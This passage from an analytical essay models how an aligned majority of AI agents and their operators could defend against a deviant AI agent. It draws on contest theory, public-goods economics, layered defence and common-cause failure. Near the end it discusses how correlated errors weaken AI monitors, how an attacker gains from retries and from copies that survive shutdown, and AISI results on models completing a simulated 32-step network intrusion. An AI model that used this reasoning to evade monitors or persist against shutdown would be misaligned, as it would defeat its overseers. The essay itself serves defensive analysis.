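The lottery rule can also be combined with fixed budgets, this time as strict limits. Both sides then do best to spread their resources evenly, so the defender holds each front with probability X/(X + Y), which equals 1 − s, where s is the deviant share. The chance of at least one breach across n fronts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. This is the formula for repeated attempts, with s as the chance per attempt and n as the number of attempts. At a thousand to one, the risk across 1,000 fronts is therefore 63 per cent, the same as for 1,000 attempts with a one-in-a-thousand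 chance each. For a 95 per cent chance of holding all 100 fronts, the deviant share can be at most about 0.05 per cent, roughly half the limit under the larger-force rule.

Under both rules, the tolerable share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and that agreement matters more than the exact figures. Under the larger-force rule, the defender could avoid all risk below the even point if the attacker could not save up, but under the lottery rule it cannot, because even a tiny attack has some chance of beating a much bigger defence.

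The attacker's best strategy depends on which of the two rules applies. With lottery odds, an attack of 1 unit against a defence of 9 succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and a second unit on the same front adds only another 8 percentage points, so the attacker does better to spread out. When the larger force always wins, small attacks on well-defended fronts are useless, so the attacker does better to concentrate. In *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, Kovenock and Roberson (2017) found that the attacker attacks a single random target in every equilibrium under this second rule, a pattern they call "guerrilla warfare".

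Real conflicts presumably fall between pure luck and pure strength. A more general rule gives an attacking force A a chance of Aʳ/(Aʳ + Dʳ) against a defending force D, where a higher r reduces the role of luck. Setting r = 1 gives the lottery, and as r grows without limit, the rule approaches the version in which the larger force always wins. At r = 3, an attack of 1 against a defence of 9 succeeds only about once in 700 attempts. Kovenock and Roberson regard the larger-force version as a useful benchmark whenever r is above 2, based on results for contests over a single target.

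### A test in the laboratory

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta tested both rules on 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. In each round, a defender and an attacker secretly divided tokens among four targets. The defender won a prize of 200 by holding all four, and the attacker won its own prize by taking at least one. Both lost the tokens they used.

The experiment had four versions. Half of the students played under the lottery rule and half under the larger-force rule, and each student played 20 rounds with an attacker's prize of 40 and 20 with a prize of 80. Students switched roles halfway through each set of 20 and faced a randomly chosen opponent every round. They earned $25 on average, including a fixed fee of $20.

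The larger-force version tests the same formula, although the players had prizes instead of budgets. If the two prizes replace X and Y, the predicted chance of holding is 1 − (4 × 40)/(2 × 200), or 60 per cent, when the attacker's prize is 40. When the attacker's prize is 80, the other case applies and the predicted chance is 200/(2 × 4 × 80), or 31 per cent.

| Rule and attacker's prize | Defence held, predicted | Defence held, observed | Attackers using at most one target, predicted | Attackers using at most one target, observed |
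|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 48% | 49% | 0% | 54% |
| Lottery, 80 | 26% | 32% | 0% | 51% |
| Larger force wins, 40 | 60% | 67% | 100% | 89% |
| Larger force wins, 80 | 31% | 32% | 100% | 81% |

Success rates were within seven percentage points of the theory's predictions in every version. Defenders also behaved much as predicted. Under the larger-force rule with the higher prize for the attacker, the theory predicted that they would cover all four targets 62.5 per cent of the time and none 37.5 per cent of the time. They covered all four 62 per cent of the time and none 30 per cent of the time, and seldom covered only some. People therefore do seem to discover that defending only some of the targets is worthless here, even when the alternative is to defend none.

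Attackers under the lottery rule departed from the theory most clearly. The theory predicts that they always attack all four targets, but they did so only 24 per cent of the time with the low prize and 32 per cent with the high one. More than half the time they attacked one target or none. Kovenock and colleagues suspect that attackers followed a rule of thumb and concentrated on one target because one success is enough. This weakens the theory's apparent success under the other rule, since the same habit would produce the predicted behaviour there without any strategic reasoning.

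It is less clear that attacking a single target reduced the attackers' earnings. Kovenock and colleagues estimate that under the lottery rule, single-target attacks earned an average of 3.8 tokens with the low prize, compared with 6.7 for attacks on all four targets. With the high prize, they earned 23.4 and 29.5 respectively. These estimates exclude attackers who spent more than twice the predicted amount. When those attackers are included, the difference nearly disappears, at 2.8 against 3.1 with the low prize and 23.1 against 22.8 with the high prize.

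Attackers and defenders also both spent too much, as people usually do in contest experiments. They spent 21 to 47 per cent more than predicted under the lottery rule. Defenders facing the higher attacker's prize were predicted to break even but lost an average of 14 tokens a round. They should also have spent less when the attacker's prize rose, because their prospects were worse. They did cut their spending under the larger-force rule, from 24.4 tokens per target to 15.8, but barely changed it under the lottery rule, from 19.4 to 19.3.

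Periods of intense terrorist activity are fairly rare, and a common explanation is that terrorists lack the resources to attack everywhere all the time. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that infrequent attacks may instead reflect strategy, because attackers in the experiment concentrated their attacks or held back even when they had the resources to do more. This is a good reason not to assume that a quiet period means a group is weak, but an experiment in which students divide tokens among four boxes can't show why any actual group holds back.

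The experiment supports the formula for small numbers of targets. It had only four targets, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands at which a large majority loses its advantage, and no participant had a thousand times another's resources.

### What the model takes for granted

The contest lasts for one round. If both sides recover their resources and play again, a 5 per cent risk per round grows to 40 per cent over ten rounds, assuming that the rounds are independent and that a failed attack does not expose the attacker. To keep the total risk over 100 rounds at 5 per cent, the defender would need about 975nY units, almost a hundred times what it needs for one round. With 100 fronts, that is nearly 100,000 aligned agents for every deviant one.

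In the model, neither side can see the other's plan. Kovenock and Roberson defend this assumption for cases such as border or network security, where defenders can move patrols or monitoring around faster than an attacker can observe them. Defences that stay in place are less effective, as Paarporn and Marden show for a contest in which the values of the fronts add up. With twice the attacker's resources, the defender keeps 75 per cent of the total value if it places everything in secret, but only 50 per cent if it has to place everything in public beforehand. In the all-or-nothing contest, a fixed and visible defence of X/n on every front doubles the risk below the even point, from nY/(2X) to nY/X, because the attacker no longer wastes resources on strikes that are too weak or stronger than necessary.

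This analysis assumes that both sides know all the fronts. A front that everyone has overlooked does little harm, but if only the attacker discovers it, almost any force is enough to win there. A weak attacker therefore has good reason to look for one. Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010), in *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, studied a Blotto game in which each side can add battlefields before fighting. Once the gap in resources is wide enough, the weaker side chooses to add them and the stronger side never does. Their game does not have the all-or-nothing rule, under which extra fronts would help the attacker even more. Defenders, in turn, can reduce the risk by closing fronts. Below the even point, disconnecting half of the dangerous systems from the network halves the risk, just as doubling the majority would, provided that disconnection really removes them as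 targets.

A further assumption is that the majority pools its resources and can send any unit to any front. Separate owners may not cooperate, and even willing defenders may have the wrong skills. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn calculate how much flexible resources help a defender against two types of attack, each with its own attacking budget. Suppose the attacker has 3 units for one type and 1 for the other, while the defender has 2 units that work only against the stronger attack and 10 that work only against the weaker. By their formula, the defence holds 31 per cent of the time. If the 10 units could also be used against the stronger attack, at 80 per cent effectiveness, the defender would use more than half of them there and hold 66 per cent of the time. A majority of highly specialised agents can therefore be much weaker than its size suggests.

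Finally, the formula holds only if each unit of defence protects just the front where it is placed, and the attacker needs to win just one front. The second condition fails when targets are arranged in redundant layers. The first fails when one effort protects every front at once, as when a single software fix reaches every machine that runs the program. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) calls this kind of spending an infrastructure investment. If all defence worked this way, the number of fronts, n, would drop out of the formula, and a majority of a thousand to one would face a risk of 0.05 per cent.

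## Will the aligned majority defend as one?

The formula for pooled budgets treats the aligned majority as a single defender. In practice, the agents belong to many companies, governments and individuals. An aligned agent does what its owner wants, and its owner may not want to pay for anyone else's security. The share of the majority's resources that goes into the common defence therefore depends on what each owner gains by contributing.

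### Who pays for a shared defence

In Varian's model, owner i gains vᵢ if the shared system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ. Their expected payoff is P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ, where F is the effort level given by the aggregation rule. Each owner adds effort until another unit would cost more than the extra safety is worth to them, so where they stop depends on the benefit-cost ratio, vᵢ/cᵢ.

Suppose that P(F) = F/(F + 1), which is the lottery rule against an attack of fixed strength 1. An owner then stops when F reaches √(v/c) − 1. Take a bank, a hospital and a shop that each value a working system at 100 but have different costs:

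| Owner | Cost per unit of effort | Benefit-cost ratio | Level at which it stops | Chance that the system works at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 | 100 | 9 | 90% |
| Hospital | 4 | 25 | 4 | 80% |
| Shop | 25 | 4 | 1 | 50% |

Under total effort, the owner with the highest ratio, the bank, supplies all the effort, 9 units. The hospital and the shop contribute nothing because 9 units is already more than either would supply on its own. Under weakest link, the owner with the lowest ratio, the shop, stops at 1 unit. Any higher effort by the others would be wasted, so all three supply 1 unit and the system works half the time.

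Neither outcome is the best one for the three owners together. Under total effort, the bank ignores the 200 that the others stand to gain. If it counted their gains too, it would supply about 16 units and the system would work 94 per cent of the time. Under weakest link, the best common level is about 2.2 units each, which gives the system a 68 per cent chance of working. Moving to that level would cut the shop's expected payoff from 25 to 14, but raise the bank's from 49 to 66 and the hospital's from 46 to 60.

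Adding owners has opposite effects under the two rules. Suppose each owner is equally likely to have the costs of the bank, the hospital or the shop:

| Number of owners | Average chance that the system works, total effort | Average chance that the system works, weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 86% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 51% |

A larger group is more likely to include someone with very low costs, who helps everyone under total effort, and someone with very high costs, who holds everyone back under weakest link. Varian finds that adding more owners changes nothing under either rule if they are all identical. Under weakest link, identical owners can reach the level of effort that is best for the group without outside help. The main danger under that rule is therefore an owner with unusually high costs or little to lose, and free riding matters less.

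### When the attacker responds

The attack in this example has a fixed strength, but in Chowdhury and Topolyan's contest the attackers choose their effort too. When every player values victory at 100, the defenders' best stable outcome is the even contest described earlier, in which the attacker and each defender put in 25 units of effort. Infinitely many other stable outcomes are worse for the defenders. If the attacker values victory at v and each defender values it at w, the defenders can settle at any common effort D up to vw²/(v + w)². The attacker's best reply is √(vD) − D, and the defence then holds with probability √(D/v).

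| Each defender spends | The attacker spends | Chance that the defence holds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 20% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |

Every defender would be better off in the first row. But a defender who expects the others to spend 4 gains nothing by spending more, because the lowest effort would still be 4.

One defender who values success less than the others do has the same effect as mistrust. Suppose nine defenders value success at 100 and a tenth values it at 25. The upper limit on D now depends on the tenth defender's stake, so it falls from 25 to 4, and the best available chance that the defence holds falls from 50 to 20 per cent.

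Attackers can also free-ride on each other. If one attacker values victory at 100 and another at 60, there is a stable outcome in which only the second one attacks. Defenders who each value success at 100 then succeed 62.5 per cent of the time, so a second deviant agent with its own goals can weaken the attack.

Pooling makes the greatest difference when the defenders' efforts are added together. Chowdhury and Topolyan show that only the defenders with the highest stake then contribute, and that their total effort is only what one of them would contribute alone. A thousand owners who each value success at 100 would contribute 25 units in total and defend successfully half the time. If they acted as one, with a joint stake of 100,000, they would contribute about 100 units in total, or a tenth of a unit each, and succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. Under weakest link, a thousand equal owners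 would contribute no more than 25 units each even if they decided jointly, because raising the lowest effort by one unit would take a thousand units in total.

In this contest the attacker never gives up, because even a small attack has some chance of succeeding. Varian sketches a different contest, in which success depends on the difference between defence and attack. If the defender has a lower ratio of cost to stake than the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to deter it. Pooling a thousand equal stakes divides the defender's ratio by a thousand, which could deter an attacker that cares about cost.

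### Insuring instead of protecting

Owners can also limit their own losses. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang modelled users who can spend money on protection, such as a firewall, or on "self-insurance", such as backups. Protection makes a successful attack on the network less likely. Self-insurance reduces only the user's own loss, but it works whatever the others do.

Suppose each user faces an expected loss of 100 from attacks, and full protection costs 20 while full insurance costs 40. Under weakest link, everyone is best off if all protect fully. But if the least protected user stops at 70 per cent of full protection, the others gain nothing by protecting more than that. Matching that level would cost them 14 and leave an expected loss of 30, for a total of 44. Insurance is cheaper at 40, so they all insure and nobody protects. Insurance becomes the cheaper choice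 when the lowest level of protection falls below 75 per cent. The general formula for this threshold is (E − c)/(E − b), where E is the expected loss, b the cost of full protection and c the cost of full insurance.

Grossklags and colleagues conclude that the slightest rumour of a defection can make a large network abandon protection. With the costs above, a user should switch to insurance once the chance that at least one other user neglects protection altogether exceeds 20 per cent. If each user has a 0.1 per cent chance of neglecting it, about 224 other users are enough to pass that threshold.

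*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) finds that full protection is even harder to reach when users differ. If insurance is cheaper than protection for even one user, no one can reach full protection.

Grossklags and colleagues find that, under total effort, protection becomes less likely as a network grows. This seems to contradict Varian's results, but the two models treat effort differently. In Varian's model, each unit of effort counts in full for everybody, like a software fix that all users can install. In Grossklags and colleagues' model, security depends on the average effort, so each of N users receives only 1/N of the benefit of their own work. With an expected loss of 100 and a protection cost of 20, nobody protects once there are more than five users. A large majority therefore helps much more when its work can be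 shared than when each machine needs separate attention.

Owners may also learn the wrong lesson from everyday attacks. Grossklags and colleagues analyse a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker harms only the least protected user. Each user wants to be slightly better protected than the worst, and for almost all costs and losses, users spend more than is best for the group. A central planner would offer the attacker a decoy computer (a honeypot) and spend very little on protecting the rest. Companies used to such attacks have a reason to stay better protected than their careless neighbours but not to help them.

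These are theoretical results about users who calculate perfectly, and backups cannot insure anyone against a catastrophe. But a company can lose no more than it owns, and any harm beyond that falls on other people, so the company is in effect already insured against most of the harm from a catastrophe.

### Liability and minimum standards

The law can make owners take account of each other's losses. Under total effort, Varian would fine the owner who can reduce the risk most cheaply. If the bank had to pay a fine of 200, equal to the others' combined loss, whenever the system failed, it would supply the 16 units that are best for all three. Strict liability also works in this simple case. The bank would pay the same sum to the victims, whether or not it had been careless. Because they would be compensated, the hospital and the shop would have no reason to protect the system, but the best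 plan requires no effort from them. Varian warns that in more general cases compensation distorts the victims' behaviour, and that each failure would probably attract many people seeking the largest possible payment.

Under weakest link, owners who expected full compensation would neglect their own links, so Varian recommends a negligence rule instead. A court sets a level of due care, and if the system fails, only owners who fell below that level must pay the others' losses. Suppose the court sets the level at 2.2 units and the bank and the hospital comply. The shop can expect a payoff of 14 if it complies too. If it stays at 1 unit, it can expect to lose 75, because half the time the system fails and it owes 200. Other stable outcomes remain possible, but a published standard gives everyone the same level to aim for.

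The negligence rule requires a court that can determine the right level, identify which link broke and collect the money. A small shop may not have 200 to pay, and after a catastrophe there may be no court. For the worst harms, a regulator would have to enforce the standard in advance, through inspections and the power to shut systems down.

Even then, compliance would be imperfect. Grossklags and colleagues cite a 2007 survey in which 35 per cent of white-collar employees admitted to breaking security policies. Even if each of a thousand operators independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of meeting a standard, at least one would probably fall short. A minimum standard therefore makes breaches rarer but cannot by itself secure a system that a single lapse can destroy.

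Letting owners see each other's efforts can help without a regulator. Varian shows that if owners under weakest link choose their efforts in turn and can see earlier choices, they always reach the highest stable level. In the example, this guarantees 1 unit from everyone, but the level stays well below 2.2 because the shop's costs are no lower. Publishing each owner's level of security would also show an attacker where to strike.

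### Paying for the weakest member

The other owners can also pay for the shop's defence. Suppose the bank can do the shop's security work for 1 per unit, the same as it spends on its own. The hospital then has the lowest ratio, so the level rises from 1 to 4 and the system works 80 per cent of the time. The bank spends 8 instead of 1, but its expected payoff rises from 49 to 72. The hospital's payoff rises from 46 to 64 and the shop's from 25 to 80.

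The eradication of smallpox worked much the same way. The disease would survive if even one country failed to stop it, so rich countries had a reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* estimates that industrialised countries saved about $350 million a year by no longer vaccinating. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, international donors contributed $98 million to the whole campaign, and the countries where smallpox was endemic contributed $200 million. On these figures, the savings covered the donors' contribution in under four months.

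The campaign nevertheless nearly failed for lack of money. Miller, Barrett and Henderson write in *Control and Eradication* that the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) voted unanimously for eradication in 1959 but provided little funding. Some 30 countries stopped transmission over the next seven years, but the disease persisted in Brazil, Indonesia, the Indian subcontinent and most of sub-Saharan Africa. A later resolution, with an annual budget of just $2.4 million, barely passed, and WHO launched an intensified campaign in 1967. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* notes that Brazil and many African countries had declined to start vaccination programmes. It judges that WHO's dedicated funds, though small, were critical in persuading countries to do more.

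According to Global Policy, the economist Scott Barrett attributes the shortage to each rich country expecting another to pay. Stopping the disease everywhere was a weakest-link task, but raising the money was a total-effort one, because a dollar from any donor bought the same amount of vaccine. Relying on donors to pay for the weakest member therefore brings back the free riding that the weakest-link rule had discouraged.

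Money also helps only where someone is able to use it. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* recounts that the last endemic case of smallpox occurred in 1977 in Somalia, whose government could then help isolate the patient and vaccinate contacts. That government fell in 1991, and the world probably could not eradicate smallpox today, according to the article. Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, suggests that a stable community of states might itself count as a collective good, because a failed state can be the weak link in many common efforts. Sometimes the last country with a disease has little to gain from eliminating it, even after all the others have done so. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* concludes that the others must then offer that country rewards or threaten it with penalties.

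Defence against a deviant agent is harder to finance than eradicating a disease. Miller and colleagues distinguish eradication, after which countries can stop or greatly reduce their efforts, from control, which costs money every year. Computer security is a form of control, so donors could never stop paying. Subsidies could also tempt operators to neglect their own security until somebody else paid for it. Unlike a virus, a capable attacker would also search for the operator with the weakest security.

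### Which remedies suit operators of AI agents

The right remedy depends on who can fix the weakness. If thousands of operators run copies of one model, its developer may be able to fix a flaw for all of them at once. A fine on the developer would then follow Varian's rule for total effort. But only the operator can protect its own passwords, decide which systems its agents may enter and install fixes on its own machines, so a due-care standard suits those tasks better. Developers and cloud companies could also take the bank's role by providing small operators with secure settings and monitoring at no extra charge.

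A minimum standard can be stricter for some operators than for others. A weakest-link catastrophe is possible only through operators whose failure could lead to irreversible harm, such as those whose agents control dangerous laboratory equipment. Closely inspecting a few hundred of these operators would be far easier than inspecting millions of ordinary users. But identifying them all would be hard, because an attacker might reach the laboratory through a supplier that nobody thought to inspect.

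National rules also apply only within a country's borders. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett points out that a state can compel its own companies to contribute to a public good, whereas arrangements between states must be self-enforcing. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, propose international bodies that recommend to each member an action chosen so that every member gains by following it. They treat protection against computer viruses as a weaker-link good, meaning that effort above the lowest contribution still adds some protection. Countries that joined such a scheme would therefore gain some safety even if others stayed out.

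Such a scheme would not bind an operator who gains nothing from it and works where no government enforces a standard. If nobody can pay or compel that operator to comply, the others have to arrange their own systems so that the operator's failure alone cannot cause a catastrophe.

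## When do layers of defence force the attacker to succeed every time?

To keep one operator's failure from causing a catastrophe for everyone, the defenders have to put more obstacles behind that operator. This redundancy, as in the burglar's corridor, reverses the roles of the two sides. An attacker that must pass k layers has to succeed k times, while the defenders win if any one layer holds.

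Suppose a defender has three defences that each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another. If each guards a separate front and losing any front is fatal, an attack on all three fronts succeeds 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³). If all three are layered on a single front, an attack must get through every layer, which happens 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1³), or about 270 times less often.

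The figure of 0.1 per cent holds only if the layers fail independently and an attacker stopped at one layer cannot try again. It also depends on each layer's failure rate being fixed, which is more realistic for machines that wear out than for a contest between an attacker and a defender.

### Redundant networks and all-or-nothing networks

Against an attacker, a layer's chance of failing depends on how much force each side brings to it. Kovenock and Roberson worked out what both sides should do when the larger force always wins and the targets form two kinds of network. The defender has to hold every target in an all-or-nothing network, which they call a weakest-link network, but only one target in a redundant network, which they call a best-shot network. A system can contain any number of both kinds, and the defender loses everything if it loses any one network.

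Kovenock and Roberson replace the number of fronts, n, with a measure of exposure, here written E. Each target in an all-or-nothing network adds 1 to E, while a redundant network of m targets adds 1/m in total. Their result is for sides that weigh a prize against its costs, but the measure works the same way for fixed budgets. With X units of defence against Y units of attack, the chance of a breach is EY/(2X), as long as X is at least EY.

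One system in their paper has five networks in a row: three all-or-nothing networks with two targets each, and two redundant networks with five targets each. E is therefore 2 + 2 + 2 + 1/5 + 1/5, or 6.4, and the six targets without a backup account for 94 per cent of it. Adding a backup lowers E most where a target has none. Doubling the size of both redundant networks would lower E only to 6.2, while giving each of the other six targets one backup would lower it to 3.4.

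Layers on every front improve the position of a thousand-to-one majority that guards 1,000 fronts:

| Layers on each front | Exposure (E) | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 500 | 25% |
| 3 | 333 | 17% |
| 10 | 100 | 5% |

Ten layers reduce the risk tenfold. Ten independent layers that each failed half the time would reduce it far more, letting through only about one attack in a thousand. The reduction is smaller here because the defending majority has the same resources however many layers it builds. In the model, it picks one layer of each front at random, puts all the force meant for that front there, and leaves the other layers empty. The attacker does not know which layer is defended, so it has to bring enough force to beat that defence at all ten. If it could see the choice, it would need hardly any force for the empty layers, and the benefit of having ten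 would disappear.

Layers help more when luck plays a part. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, showed that a system in which one surviving component is enough is the mirror image of a system that needs them all, with attacker and defender exchanged. Clark and Konrad's formula for the lottery rule therefore covers both cases. If the two sides value success equally, it gives these chances that the defence holds:

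| Number of targets | Defender must hold all of them | Defender must hold any one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 15% | 85% |
| 10 | 4% | 96% |

Hausken also found that if every front has enough layers, the defender does as well as possible, however many fronts there are. But his proof lets the number of layers grow without limit, and no one can build unlimited layers.

Few real systems divide neatly into separate networks. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity*, study a single web of connected points, such as a power grid, that an attacker wants to split in two. A group of points is a redundant network in their sense if taking all of them would split the web but saving any one would keep it connected. The defender has to save at least one point in every such group. A grid may have three lines between most of its regions but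 still send all of a city's power through one substation. That substation is a group of one, and it adds as much to E as ten separate groups of ten.

An intruder can also benefit from redundancy, if several routes lead to the same goal. Paarporn and Marden describe a network with three paths of four points each, where one side must secure every point on at least one path and the other must block all three. In their example the defender needs the path, for instance to keep a line of communication open, but an intruder inside a company's computers can be in the same position. If each step succeeds half the time, a single four-step route works 6 per cent of the time, but at least one of three separate routes works 18 per cent of the time. Defenders who consider only the route they know about will underestimate the risk if there are others.

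### When layers fail together

A *common-cause failure* is a single cause that defeats several supposedly separate defences. A power cut, for example, can switch off the alarm, the cameras and the electric locks together. Suppose again that each layer fails 10 per cent of the time, but that a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause that disables every layer at once, and the rest are independent. The shared cause then occurs 1 per cent of the time.

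| Layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

With three layers, the shared cause makes total failure about eleven times as likely. Adding more layers then barely reduces the risk, which can never fall below 1 per cent. Ten layers that share this cause are no better than two independent ones. Reducing the shared cause helps much more. If it accounted for a twentieth of failures instead of a tenth, the risk with three layers would fall from 1.1 to 0.6 per cent.

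Hausken's model assumes that components are independent, as most of this literature does. He advises merging components that depend closely on one another and treating them as one. For example, three locks that open with the same stolen password should count as one lock. It is hard to find these dependencies before an attacker does.

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. If three versions run side by side and the majority decides, a mistake in one does no harm. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases.

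Of the 27 versions, 23 gave the right answer in more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 130 such coincidences. On two tests, eight versions failed together. Some cases were harder than others, and programmers who had not copied from each other made mistakes on the same ones.

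Redundancy still helped a great deal. By Knight and Leveson's figures, an average version failed about 700 times in a million tests, while a majority vote of three randomly chosen versions would have failed about 37 times. That is a nineteenfold improvement, but it would have been several hundredfold if the versions had failed independently. The programmers were students and the program was small, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other software. But the finding does show that having different people build the layers is not enough to justify multiplying the layers' failure rates.

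The same problem arises when one AI model checks another's work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, published in 2025, Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

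*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, published the same year by Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. It also found that a model grading other models' answers gives higher marks to models similar to itself. A company that replaces a weak monitor with a strong one may therefore gain accuracy but lose some independence.

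Both studies measured mistakes in answering questions, not how often two monitors overlook the same attack. Agreement on a wrong answer also differs from the share of failures with a common cause. But if that share were as high as a half, three monitors that each missed 10 per cent of attacks would all miss the same attack 5 per cent of the time, fifty times the rate if their failures were independent. Layers of different kinds probably share fewer causes of failure. For example, a strict limit on what an agent can reach does not fail for the same reasons as a model that reads the agent's messages.

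### More guards and less security

An extra layer can also make a system less safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued this about nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, published in 2004, when many people wanted more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He gave three reasons. A new guard may be an insider who helps the attackers. Guards who know others are on duty may watch less carefully. And people who believe a site is well protected may take risks with it that they would otherwise avoid.

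Adding guards can eventually create more risk from insiders than it removes from intruders. Suppose, for illustration, that each guard independently misses an intruder half the time and has a one in a thousand chance of being an insider who can let attackers in alone. With one guard, the site is open to attack about 50 per cent of the time. This falls to a minimum of 1.1 per cent with nine guards, then rises to 2.0 per cent with twenty, nearly all of it from insiders.

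In Kovenock and Roberson's terms, a guard who can open the gate alone is both an extra layer and a new target that the defender must not lose. Adding one to a front with two layers lowers that front's exposure from 1/2 to 1/3, but adds an exposure of 1 for the new target. The remedy is to let guards raise an alarm or stop an action, but not authorise one. An AI monitor that can halt other agents but holds no passwords is much less useful to capture, although an attacker who captured it could still switch off the alarm or stop useful work.

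Sagan's argument is about possible effects, and its strength depends on how large they are. Knight and Leveson's voting programs show that imperfect redundancy can still be well worth having. Sagan's point about overconfidence is harder to quantify, but it applies directly to the three-layer calculation. An operator who believes the risk is 0.1 per cent may connect a dangerous system that nobody would connect if they believed the risk was 1.1 per cent.

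### The intruder's dilemma

A long attack can face the equivalent of many layers of defence even if nobody designed them. An intruder in a company's network usually has to take a series of steps, and someone could notice any of them. Security practitioners often speak of the defender's dilemma, that an intruder needs to exploit only one weakness. TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), a post by the security specialist Richard Bejtlich, also describes an "intruder's dilemma", that the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to begin responding.

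Bejtlich adds that the problem gets worse for the intruder as the attack grows, because every further machine it enters can give it away. If each step succeeds unnoticed with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance of completing 32 steps is that probability raised to the 32nd power:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
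| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A long chain of defences usually stops an attacker that fails at one step in twenty, but one that fails at one step in a hundred usually gets through. Small improvements in an AI model's reliability in this range can therefore greatly increase its chance of success.

The table also assumes that the first failure ends the attack. If the attacker can start again without penalty, ten attempts at 19 per cent each give it an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, by the formula for repeated attempts. Being able to retry individual steps helps the attacker even more. With one retry allowed at each step, the chance of passing a step rises from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and the chance of completing the whole chain rises from 19 to 92 per cent. A layer that only blocks an attempt therefore adds little protection if the attacker can try it again.

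Detection helps most when it removes the attacker. Suppose the attacker keeps making attempts with a 19 per cent chance each until it either succeeds or the defenders expel it for good:

| Chance that a failed attempt leads to expulsion | Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 19% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 1% | 96% |

If a defender expels the attacker after one failure in ten, halving the chance that each attempt succeeds would lower the attacker's eventual chance of success from 71 to 52 per cent. Expelling the attacker after one failure in two instead would lower it from 71 to 32 per cent. But expelling software is harder than arresting a burglar. If a deviant agent has copies elsewhere, or still holds the passwords it stole, shutting down the detected copy does not end the attack.

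Defenders can only detect what they can see, and Bejtlich points out that security teams often do not own the computers they protect, so they cannot decide how much those computers record. In TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), he argues that no intruder is too skilled to detect, because none can hide perfectly and for ever. He accepts that an intruder who stays only briefly and takes little is harder to find, but considers both conditions good for the defence.

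That is a reasonable consolation when the harm is stolen data, since a thief who has to hurry takes less. It doesn't help when the harm comes from a single act at the end of the chain, because an intruder who needs ten minutes at the controls of a dangerous machine loses nothing by leaving quickly. To prevent this kind of catastrophe, the defenders have to detect the approach and respond before the last step.

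### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far models can get along such a chain. It built a simulated company network, or cyber range, called "The Last Ones". According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the task is to steal data from a protected internal database in 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes.

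Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole chain. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

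If all 32 steps were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt, a success rate of 3 in 10 would imply a 96.3 per cent chance of passing each step, and 6 in 10 would imply 98.4 per cent. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the success rate. The real steps were probably not equally hard, because under these assumptions a model with a success rate of 3 in 10 should complete about 18 steps on average, and Mythos Preview completed 22. The success rates are also rough, because each model made only ten attempts.

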